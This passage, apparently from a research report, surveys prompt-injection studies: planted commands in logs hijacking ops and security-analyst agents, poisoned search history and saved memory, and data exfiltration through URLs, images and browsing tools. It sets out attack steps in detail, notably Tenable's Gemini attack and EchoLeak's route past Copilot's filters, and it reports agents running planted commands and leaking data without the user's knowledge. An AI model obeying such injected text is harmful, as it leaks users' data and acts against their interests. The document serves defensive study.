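Shah tested eight models in April 2026. Each model received every attack text five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per set. The standard instructions, which Shah calls "active", told the agent it could investigate and fix problems. Another set told it not to execute any fixes, and the third told it to execute fixes directly.

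Shah reports a hijack rate and an influence rate. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. The influence rate is the share in which the agent issued any dangerous command, including one it had written itself. The table shows both rates under the standard instructions and the rate of dangerous commands on the harmless controls. The last column shows the hijack rate when the instructions forbade fixes.

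| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on controls | Hijack rate, fixes forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
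| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The hijack rate can understate an attack's success. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system if the test software had let it run. This counted as influence rather than a hijack because the issued command no longer exactly matched the planted one.

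How the injected text was disguised often mattered more than the command it contained. GPT-4o followed a text that cited an operating procedure in all five trials, but never followed one containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in five trials. The reason given in Devstral's output for following injected text was that the logs documented the resolution.

Six of the texts tried to make the agent run the attacker's own program, as Tenet's forged error reports did. Under the standard instructions, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials, and GPT-4o in 22. The two Claude models did not comply in any trial, under any of the instructions.

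### Dangerous commands without an attacker

The influence rate has a different weakness, because an agent may run dangerous commands without any attack. The ten harmless texts give a rough estimate of how often this happens. They contain realistic errors and reports of incidents that engineers have already resolved. Some of the reports list the repairs made at the time, and an agent that repeats one may do damage even though nobody has tried to mislead it.

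Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 control trials, so a large part of its 99.4 percent influence rate may come from a tendency to run almost any command it reads. The attacks still raised the rate by about 55 percentage points, and Llama's high hijack rate shows that it usually copied the attacker's exact words.

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands less often in the attack trials (15.6 percent) than in the control trials (18 percent), so its influence rate gives no evidence that the attacks had any effect. Its hijack rate does give evidence of an effect, because in 14 of 160 trials its first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word, which is very unlikely to be chance. Opus also flagged an injection in 80 percent of the attack trials. Perhaps noticing the injections made it more careful in general and offset the harm, but Shah didn't test that explanation.

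A hijack rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 controls. At the same rate, the controls would have produced about ten. The planted texts seem to have changed what Sonnet did, even though it flagged an injection in 72 percent of those trials.

These comparisons are only approximate. There are only ten controls, and they are not the attack texts with the payloads removed. The test software flagged commands as dangerous by matching patterns that Shah describes as unvalidated, and some of the flagged commands may have been reasonable steps in an investigation. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if five attempts at the same text were independent.

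### One sentence that stopped most commands

Shah's simplest defence was an instruction telling the agent to investigate and report but not to execute any fixes. It cut the hijack rate to below 2 percent for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30 percent of trials. It also eliminated dangerous commands on the controls for all eight models.

The instruction works partly by preventing the agent from making repairs. It may also leave the attacker a way around it, because an agent that obeyed could still report the planted repair as the solution, for an engineer to carry out. Shah counted only commands, not advice, but Pasquini and colleagues would have counted that report as a successful attack. For Llama, the instruction wasn't strong enough to stop even the commands. Removing the agent's tool for running commands would have stopped them all.

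Shah also tested four guardrails, which are separate filters that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attack texts, the one with "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's freely available classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a control. Amazon's filter couldn't catch any because it didn't inspect the results of tool calls.

All of the guardrails detected the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log format, although he gives no detailed figures. He explains that the timestamps, service names and error codes make a command look like part of normal operations. Developers train these filters largely on open attempts to override a model, and a numbered repair procedure looks nothing like one. The detectors also failed against AIOpsDoom, but the causes may differ. Unlike Shah's payloads, which were detectable on their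 own, Pasquini and colleagues' payloads were misleading advice even out of context.

Checking the agent's commands worked better than checking the text it read, because a dangerous command has recognisable parts wherever it comes from. Shah calls this a partial success. He reported the weaknesses to Google and Microsoft. Google answered that its reward programme does not cover bypasses of its AI safety guardrails, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

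### An analyst that overlooks the intruder

An AI system with no tools can still cause harm by giving bad advice. Security teams use language models to read the records of possible break-ins and decide which ones deserve attention. Because an attack on a website leaves its text in the log, an attacker can include a note in the same request that makes the attack seem harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack, such as SQL injection or an attempt to guess passwords. They added a payload to one field of each malicious entry. The model read each entry and had to classify it, summarise it or advise on a response. The study compared four kinds of payload:

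- A direct override told the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A claim of false authority said that a security administrator had approved the entry.
- An imitation of the log's structure added a fake end marker, followed by a forged verdict.
- A disguised instruction began with a label suggesting encoded text, although the rest was in plain English.

When the model classified log entries with no defence, false authority made it label 68 percent of the malicious entries as benign, and imitated structure made it mislabel 17 percent. The direct override and the disguised instruction never worked.

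The order changed when the model wrote summaries. Imitated structure succeeded 96 percent of the time, and false authority 49 percent. The misleading summaries rarely called the entry benign explicitly. More often they left out the attack, made it sound minor or concluded that nobody needed to act, so searching them for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

Pandey and Bhujang don't report how GPT-4o mini summarized malicious entries without injected instructions, but the results for the disguised instruction are fairly good evidence that the model doesn't simply write poor summaries. That instruction was attached to the same kinds of attack, and the model didn't leave out or excuse the attack in any of those summaries.

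The model's advice was less vulnerable. With no defence, imitated structure led the model to recommend inaction in 39 percent of cases, and false authority did so in 34 percent. The direct override, which never worked in classification, succeeded in 9 percent of advice cases and 7 percent of summaries.

### What the average leaves out

Pandey and Bhujang compared the undefended model with three defences. Structured prompting put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. Sanitising added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. Constrained output used the same labels but limited the model's answer to a few fixed choices.

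With no defence, the average success rate across all payloads and tasks was 26.6 percent. The average is low mainly because half of the payloads hardly ever worked. It rises to about 50 percent without the direct override and the disguised instruction, which an attacker would have good reason to leave out. The next table gives the success rate of the best payload for each task, followed by the overall average.

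| Defence | Best payload, classification | Best payload, summary | Best payload, advice | Average of all payloads and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompting | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Sanitising | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

A company that chooses a defence by its average result could easily choose the wrong one for its task. Constrained output is the best defence on average, but against the most effective payload for each task it does no better than sanitising and possibly a little worse. These differences are mostly too small to be reliable with 120 malicious entries per condition. Structured prompting looks useful in classification, but it leaves three quarters of the summaries vulnerable to payloads that imitate the prompt's structure.

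In classification, false claims of authority succeeded 15 percent of the time with structured prompting and 33 percent with constrained output, although the model received the same labelled fields in both cases. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has fewer possible answers, a claim of authority leads it to choose "benign" more often. Constrained output prevents the model from repeating the attacker's words, but those words can still affect its choice.

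The sanitising filter removes only phrases that look like injections, so an attacker can look for wording it misses. AIOpsShield instead removes everything an outsider wrote. A security analyst would find that hard to accept, because the intruder's text is often the main evidence of the intrusion.

The tests used one small model and synthetic logs. Real logging systems often cut off long fields and alter their contents, which might help or hinder the attacker. The payloads were fixed in advance, so the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

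Pandey and Bhujang also showed how quickly such figures go out of date. They built a simple simulated analyst from the success rates in earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would hide 92 percent of malicious entries in undefended classification. In the test with the real model, direct overrides hid none. Developers had apparently trained models against the best-known wording, so it was far less effective than the older results suggested. The payloads that succeeded in 2026 could also become less effective.

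### Larger logs and newer models

All three studies found that injected text works better when it fits the log than when it openly orders the model to disregard instructions. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about framing. A security team therefore can't conclude that a model is safe because it refuses when "ignore previous instructions" is pasted into a log.

The success rates are harder to apply to a working company, partly because they depend on how much other text surrounds the poisoned log. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, models summarised batches of logs, and a single poisoned log among ten succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs. Among 100 logs, the rate was 1.2 percent when the poisoned log was repeated and zero when it was disguised, although the text reached the model every time. Pandey and Bhujang's model processed each entry separately, so it didn't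 read other entries alongside the payload.

A large log may therefore give an AI agent some protection. But agents usually search for errors instead of reading everything, and an attacker can generate many errors. AIOpsDoom caused the incident the agent was investigating, so its payloads were probably more prominent than a single poisoned entry in an ordinary day's logs.

The age of the tested models is another problem, since no one seems to have published a repeat of any of the three studies on models released since mid-2026. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey from May, describes AIOpsDoom as a direct test of telemetry manipulation and notes that much of the remaining evidence comes from general-purpose agents. Even *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a September study that planted instructions in security alerts, used Gemma 3, a small open Google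 model from 2025. Newer models may well do better, but in *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark of indirect injection, newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust.

The closest test on a recent model is in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). Canale simulated the computer systems of a large technology company, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Other software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts to close and which to send to human analysts. Canale tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

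Fixed instructions in the logs had almost no effect. Canale compared the same alerts with and without the added text and found that it made flash-lite close one attack case but didn't make Gemini 4 close any. He then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder could control, checked whether the analyst model closed the case, and tried again if it hadn't.

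This adaptive attack was more successful. Flash-lite closed 22 percent of the targeted cases after the first attempt and 56 percent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 percent after the first attempt and no more after three further attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat every field as untrusted data doesn't help much against a false statement, because the model can treat the statement as data and still believe it.

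Gemini 4's 17 percent is about four of 24 cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The attacker also learned the verdict after each attempt, which an outsider often couldn't do. But all of the successes against Gemini 4 came on the first attempt, which needed no feedback.

As in LogJack, the model's ordinary mistakes mattered at least as much as the attacks. With no injected text, Gemini 4 closed so many alerts that 12 of the 39 attacks found by the earlier software disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale therefore built a version in which a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people and the model could close others only when its confidence was very high. In three simulated periods, this version lost none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict. It lost four in three new periods generated after Canale had finalized the design.

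## How can search history and saved memory be used against an assistant?

A search history looks safer than a public server's log, which contains text from strangers, because it seems to hold only what one person typed. Google's Gemini assistant had a feature called the Search Personalization Model, which used people's past searches to tailor its answers. Someone who had searched for vegan recipes and flights to Lisbon could ask where to eat on holiday and get suggestions for vegan restaurants in Lisbon.

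To tailor an answer like this, the model has to read the past searches along with the new question. Tenable, the company that found the Cloud Assist flaw, therefore called search history "active input". If a past search contains an instruction, the model may follow it. The attacker only needs a way to add a search to someone else's history.

### Searches the victim never typed

A web page can redirect a visitor's browser to another address. The address of a Google results page contains the search terms, so a page can make the browser run a search by redirecting it to the address for that search. The visitor would normally notice, because the results would replace the page they were reading.

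Tenable's attack, published in September 2025, interrupted the redirect:

1. The victim opens the attacker's page, and a script on it starts loading a Google search address that contains the attacker's text.
2. The browser sends the request, and the text enters the victim's search history.
3. A moment later, the script cancels the redirect, so the victim stays on the attacker's page.
4. The script repeats the process with more searches.

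Google seemed to record a search only after a top-level navigation, which changes the address of the whole tab. Tenable therefore didn't use invisible frames, which load one web page inside another, although they would have been tidier.

Gemini didn't process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so Tenable split its instruction into several searches. One told Gemini to follow the instructions, and another gave a short name to the user's saved information. A third told Gemini to respond to the word "Hello" with a link whose address contained this information. Tenable also flooded the history with planted searches, which made the attack much more reliable against people who already had a long search history.

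The attack took effect only when the victim greeted Gemini, perhaps long after leaving the attacker's page. Gemini then looked up personal details such as the victim's location and put them in the link.

At this point the attacker still had nothing, because writing an address doesn't contact the server at that address. Google had already restricted the display of outside images in Gemini's answers, which a browser would have loaded automatically. The victim therefore had to click the link. (Another flaw that Tenable found, in Gemini's browsing tool, removed the need for a click.)

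Tenable gives no success rate for the attack. The victim had to visit the page, use the personalised version of Gemini, type the trigger and click the link, so the attack would probably have failed against many people.

Google responded by rolling back the vulnerable model, and Tenable says the flaw is fixed. Google also told Tenable that it was continuing to strengthen the personalisation features. The rollback changed the model that reads the search history, but Tenable mentions no change to how searches are added to that history. A web page may still be able to add searches, which could affect any other assistant that reads them.

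### Requests in the visitor's name

Web developers already knew a similar attack, cross-site request forgery (CSRF). When someone logs in to a website, their browser stores a cookie that identifies them and sends it with later requests to that site. In a CSRF attack, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. Because the cookie comes with the request, the site acts as if the visitor had made it and may, for instance, change the account's email address.

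Tenable's page also made the browser act in the visitor's name, but the searches it planted did no harm until a model read them. In ordinary CSRF, the forged request makes the damaging change directly.

Sites often block requests from other sites by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain. A search engine can't easily require one, because people also reach search results through bookmarks and links on other sites.

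In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX claimed that a CSRF request could write instructions directly into ChatGPT's memory. In its example, the user later asks ChatGPT for a program, and ChatGPT adds code that downloads and runs something from the attacker's server. The memory is tied to the account, so the instructions would apply on every device where the user logs in. LayerX withheld the technical details to keep others from copying the attack, which also makes the claim hard to check. It reported the flaw to OpenAI but doesn't say whether OpenAI has fixed it.

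### One reading, many conversations

Tenable's attack aimed to steal Gemini's saved information, but saved information can also hold the attacker's instruction. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which stores facts and preferences and reuses them in later conversations. In some systems, the model decides what to save and calls a tool to save it. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what seems worth keeping.

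*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context window.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 post by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that visits a page of travel advice containing text that human visitors can't see. A program extracts all the page's text, including the hidden part, and passes it to the model. The hidden text describes ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this claim, and when the user's flight is cancelled a month later, it recommends ABC Travel Support, which is the attacker's company.

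Faizan suggests giving each new memory a risk score before saving it. The score depends on five signals:

- The source has a poor or unknown reputation.
- The text asks for lasting influence, with phrases like "from now on" (30 points).
- It introduces an unfamiliar company, contact or web domain (30 points).
- It contradicts an existing memory (40 points).
- It concerns a sensitive subject, such as payments or emergency contacts (20 points).

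The system could then reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it or ask the user about it.

The accompanying demonstration is a short program with no language model in it. It searches the page for phrases that Faizan put there, then blocks the resulting memory with a simpler set of rules, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. Those rules would also block legitimate memories, including Faizan's own example of one, which names the Corporate Travel Portal as the official travel provider. The program would give that memory 25 points for "official" and 25 for "provider", enough to block it even if the user had confirmed it.

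### Companies that want to be remembered

Legitimate businesses have also tried to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

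As with the planted searches, the text reaches the assistant as if the user had written it. An assistant that ignores instructions on web pages might still obey this one because it arrives in the user's own message.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report a success rate. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The figures therefore show that companies are trying to plant recommendations, but not how many assistants now favour those companies.

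### Saved, retrieved and used

A poisoned memory has an effect only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately. They added payloads to ordinary documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, and paired them with 700 false memories about the user. Of these, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs and conversation, and 200 concerned how an agent should carry out tasks.

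An automated search produced the payload's wording. One language model proposed a template, another criticised the failures, and they repeated this until the template worked for many documents and many false memories. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often it acted on a false memory it retrieved during a related conversation or task.

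| Model | Saved, conversation | Saved, agent tasks | Used once retrieved, conversation | Used once retrieved, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

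Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about agent tasks, but it followed most of the ones that the researchers placed in its memory. Once a false claim is in memory, it looks like something the user said, and the model no longer sees the suspicious document it came from.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. A simpler payload, disguised as a user review, got GPT-5.5 to save a false memory about conversation only 4.2 percent of the time. The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup like Claude's or Gemini's.

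All three stages of the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3 to 66 percent of related agent tasks. When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, success never exceeded 5 percent, mostly because the system didn't retrieve the memory. An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what the user will ask about.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These cases came from attacks that had already worked in the main tests, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't give a typical success rate.

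### How long one reading lasts

Yang and colleagues followed the same payload through five memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added the payload to one tool result, usually in the first session.

With a plain payload, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers used a language model to improve the payload for each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 percent.

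The payload could also copy itself. When the agent retrieved the poisoned memory and acted on it, the memory system saved a record of that session, which could contain the instruction. With the improved payloads, 37 to 63 percent of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned text retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original entry would have left these copies in place.

Over as many as 60 sessions, the effect usually faded as the agent did other work. The exception was a system called Letta, which keeps a core memory that the agent sees in every session. Its agent still pursued the attacker's goal in about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

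When the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, Letta's rate fell to zero. With the other four systems, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 1.5 to 5.3 percent of later tasks. The older memories competed with the poisoned one for retrieval, much as the other entries in a large log can crowd out a poisoned one. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year. But with a system called Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45 percent of runs.

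Some earlier attacks were much less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one that required an agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would block it.

Search history and saved memory give an attacker different opportunities:

| | Search history | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | The user, and in Tenable's attack any site the user visited | The user, the assistant or its memory program, and indirectly anyone whose text the assistant reads |
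| How long the text lasts | While the service keeps the search and the assistant still reads it | Until someone removes it, and longer if the system has made copies |
| Whether the user can see it | Usually, as an odd entry among many real searches | Usually, on a settings page that few people have reason to open |
| How to remove it | Delete every planted search | Delete the entry and any copies or summaries based on it |

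### Labels that record the source

A filter that screens text before the assistant saves it can miss false memories, because they need not contain instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plain false statements to the memory used in a standard test, such as a claim that a user with 20 playlists had 15. They made up 1.2 percent of the stored text, and the assistant's accuracy on the 120 questions they targeted fell from 85 to 30 percent. The filter, which catches 83 percent of indirect injections in a separate test, blocked none of the 360 because it had no way to check facts such as the number of playlists.

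A provenance label, which records where a memory came from, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the content. Karunanidhi's own company makes the memory system he tested, which uses labels to rank what it retrieves. Leaving out some minor terms, the score is

score = *a* × similarity + *b* × trust

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for text from untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A trusted memory therefore starts with a lead of 0.7*b*, and a false one overtakes it if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7*b*/*a*.

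With the product's default settings (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.15), that threshold is 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference. Changing *a* to 0.45 and *b* to 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.544 and the accuracy to 47.5 percent.

The stronger setting also blocked true answers. Another test included no false statements, but the true answers carried the untrusted label, as they might if the assistant had learned them from a web page. Accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent because the system no longer retrieved any of those answers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering that text's score. He hasn't built this, and it would still let some false statements through.

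Labels seem to work better when they limit what a memory can authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that fixes each memory's authority when it is saved, based on its origin. For example, an address from an untrusted source can't become the destination for private data unless the system separately gives it more authority. With the defence, four published attacks succeeded in none of 1,152 trials, compared with 38.2 percent without it, and the agent completed just as many ordinary tasks. However, a rule about actions wouldn't stop an assistant from telling the user that they have 15 playlists.

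The label also has to stay with a memory when the system rewrites it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a workflow in future. A program that summarises memories might save this as the user's workflow, and the agent would then treat the web page's instruction as the user's habit. The paper proposes storing every memory with its source and history of changes.

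Even a permanent label fails if it records the wrong source from the start. The searches Tenable planted and the prefilled requests Microsoft described both came from the victim's own browser, so a simple label would record the user as the source. Modern browsers indicate to a website when another site started a request, and Google could in principle use this to keep such searches away from its assistant, but that would also exclude some genuine searches that people start from other sites.

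### Asking the user and forgetting

An assistant could ask the user before saving anything. This might work well against the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because a request to remember the company as a trusted source would surprise someone who only wanted a summary. It would work less well against a plausible detail about a project, especially if the assistant asked several times a day and the user had stopped reading the questions. Faizan recommends confirmation when memories conflict, and Microsoft advises people to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Neither measured how often people spot a false memory.

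Checking memories one at a time can also miss entries that do harm only in combination. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when a memory is saved are much less effective against such entries, and against other attacks subtler than direct corruption. Tenable's planted searches similarly worked together, since the one that defined a name for the saved information would have done nothing alone.

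The assistant could instead be told to ignore requests in outside documents to save memories. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple instruction reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories about the conversation only from 99.8 to 94.6 percent, but an optimised version reduced it to 1.2 percent. The optimised version also held the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2 percent, but this rose to 64.6 percent when the researchers redesigned the attack to get around the defence.

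Expiry limits the damage from memories that get past these checks, but only if the system stops using them once they expire. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it on record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five such systems an old policy, such as a rule that one reviewer could approve a software release, and its replacement. None enforced the change in every case. Two of them, one only with a non-default setting, returned both policies and always ranked the old one higher. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40 percent of trials.

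The old policies in these tests were genuine, but a false memory that the user had corrected could presumably return in the same way. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks whether each memory is still valid when the agent retrieves it. The guard relies only on information from the memory system, so it misses an outdated fact that the system never marked, unless the fact visibly conflicts with its replacement. A time limit can also miss outdated memories, because a copy made in a later session may count as a new memory with a new expiry date.

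## How does an injected instruction get data out?

If a planted instruction makes an assistant look up its user's home address, the harm comes when the address reaches a place the attacker can read. Before that, the attacker has gained nothing, because the assistant already had permission to read the address and the attacker can't see the context window. Getting the data to the attacker is called exfiltration, and it works the same way whether the instruction arrived through a log, a search history or an email. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that attackers who only want to destroy data or damage a reputation don't need this step.

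### What a web address can carry

Suppose the museum's assistant can read staff email and open web pages. Someone asks it to summarise a page, and hidden text there tells it to find the next school booking and open an address with the details filled in. The assistant then requests this invented address:

`https://lemon-cakes.example/menu?visit=Oakfield-School-14-May`

The first part, up to the single slash, identifies the server, and "/menu" identifies a page on it. Everything after the question mark is the query, which sites normally use for things like search terms. To open the page, the assistant's software connects to the server and sends it the page name and the query.

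The server's owner can now find out which school is coming and when. The details arrived with the request, so the page that comes back can be empty. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the details also end up in the server's ordinary log. Encryption doesn't help, because it hides the query from everyone except the server that receives it.

### Who sends it

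In the simplest attack, the data is sent out when the user clicks a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, written in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links.

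An image can leak data without a click, because a browser fetches images as soon as it displays the answer. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, says the researcher reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023. Messaging apps can cause the same leak when they fetch a linked page to show a preview. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through such apps, was exposed to this leak by default on Telegram. Developers can prevent it in some apps. For example, Willison (2024) noted that software posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

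An agent with a browsing tool can also fetch the address itself. In Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), ChatGPT had access to a user's Gmail account and leaked private data directly from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer could not have inspected the request. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

Other tools can send data out without a specially built address. An agent that can send email can email the data to the attacker, and one that can post publicly can post it where anyone can find it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* mentions an attack that published private email as a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent that can run commands can start a program that sends the data, as Tenet's test package did.

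The user may see nothing wrong when an agent leaks data. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a web-request tool, put a secret in its context window and asked it to summarise pages containing planted instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95 percent of those the final answer showed no sign of the leak. It did not contact that server in any of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

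The success rate probably doesn't apply to current commercial assistants, because the agent ran on a small open model with minimal instructions. But the experiment shows why checking the final answer can miss a leak, since the tool has already sent the data by then.

Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the secret into four pieces and send them separately, to get past filters that look for a complete password or key. This made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when it sent everything at once. It's unclear how well splitting hides the secret, because the published figures conflict. They report that fewer runs leaked something in the first three requests than in the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

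### Gemini's browsing tool

Tenable's search-history attack needed a click because Google had restricted outside images in Gemini's answers. Google also redirected links to one of its own addresses and cut off suspicious output. But Gemini also had a browsing tool that could open a web page and summarise it. The tool's request went straight to the page's server, so the restrictions on what an answer could display didn't apply.

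Tenable's researchers first told Gemini to send the user's saved information and visit an outside site, but the attempt failed because Gemini treated the request as suspicious. They then used "Show thinking", a feature that displays the steps Gemini takes to produce an answer, and saw the form of the internal call that Gemini used to open a page.

The researchers rewrote their instruction in that form, with a placeholder in the query for the user's saved information. They also told Gemini to look at the saved information first, which Tenable says was crucial. Gemini replaced the placeholder with the real information and requested the address, without having to show the user a link or an image. The researchers confirmed on their own server that the request contained their mock victim's data.

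The thinking display helped the researchers write the attack, but the victim didn't need to have it open. An attacker could have learned the form of the call in their own conversations with Gemini. Tenable didn't publish a test that changed only the form of the instruction, so we can't tell how much the form mattered compared with the rest of the wording.

Hiding the display might not have kept such details secret. United Nations University reports that the security company Varonis got past the defences of Microsoft's consumer Copilot by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until it explained how to get around the block.

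Tenable says Google now prevents indirect prompt injections from exfiltrating data through browsing, but it doesn't explain how the fix works or mention any change to the thinking display. Tenable calls the combination of a prompt injection and the browsing tool "reliable" but gives no success rate.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's email, files and chats to answer employees' questions. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee one email and steal what Copilot had retrieved. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

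For the attack to work, Copilot had to retrieve the email when answering a later question. The researchers therefore divided the email into sections presented as guides to workplace topics, such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. When an employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential company documents.

The discoverers' own report, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how they got past the protections in turn:

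1. **Injection classifier.** Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email, which seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. **Link removal.** Copilot removed outside links written in the usual Markdown form. It missed a second form, in which the address appears on a separate line from the link text.
3. **Image removal.** The same second form also worked for images, which the browser tries to load without a click.
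4. **Content-Security-Policy.** This list tells the browser where a page may load images from. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed Microsoft Teams, and a Teams service would fetch any address it received.

The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the secret in the address. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. The email also included a request that its recipient not refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't name it as a source.

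The employee didn't have to click anything, but the attack worked only if they asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. That requirement offers little protection, since Copilot is designed to answer such questions.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The study rates eight kinds of defence against each step, but these ratings are theoretical because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. They expect a list of permitted addresses to stop the leak, but it would do so only if nothing on the list forwards requests elsewhere. Copilot's list failed because it allowed such forwarding.

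### Images and permitted destinations

An interface that never loads outside images would have stopped EchoLeak's final version. It would also keep users from seeing photographs, maps or charts from the web in their answers. A developer could allow images from trusted sites only, but then has to be sure that those sites won't pass requests on.

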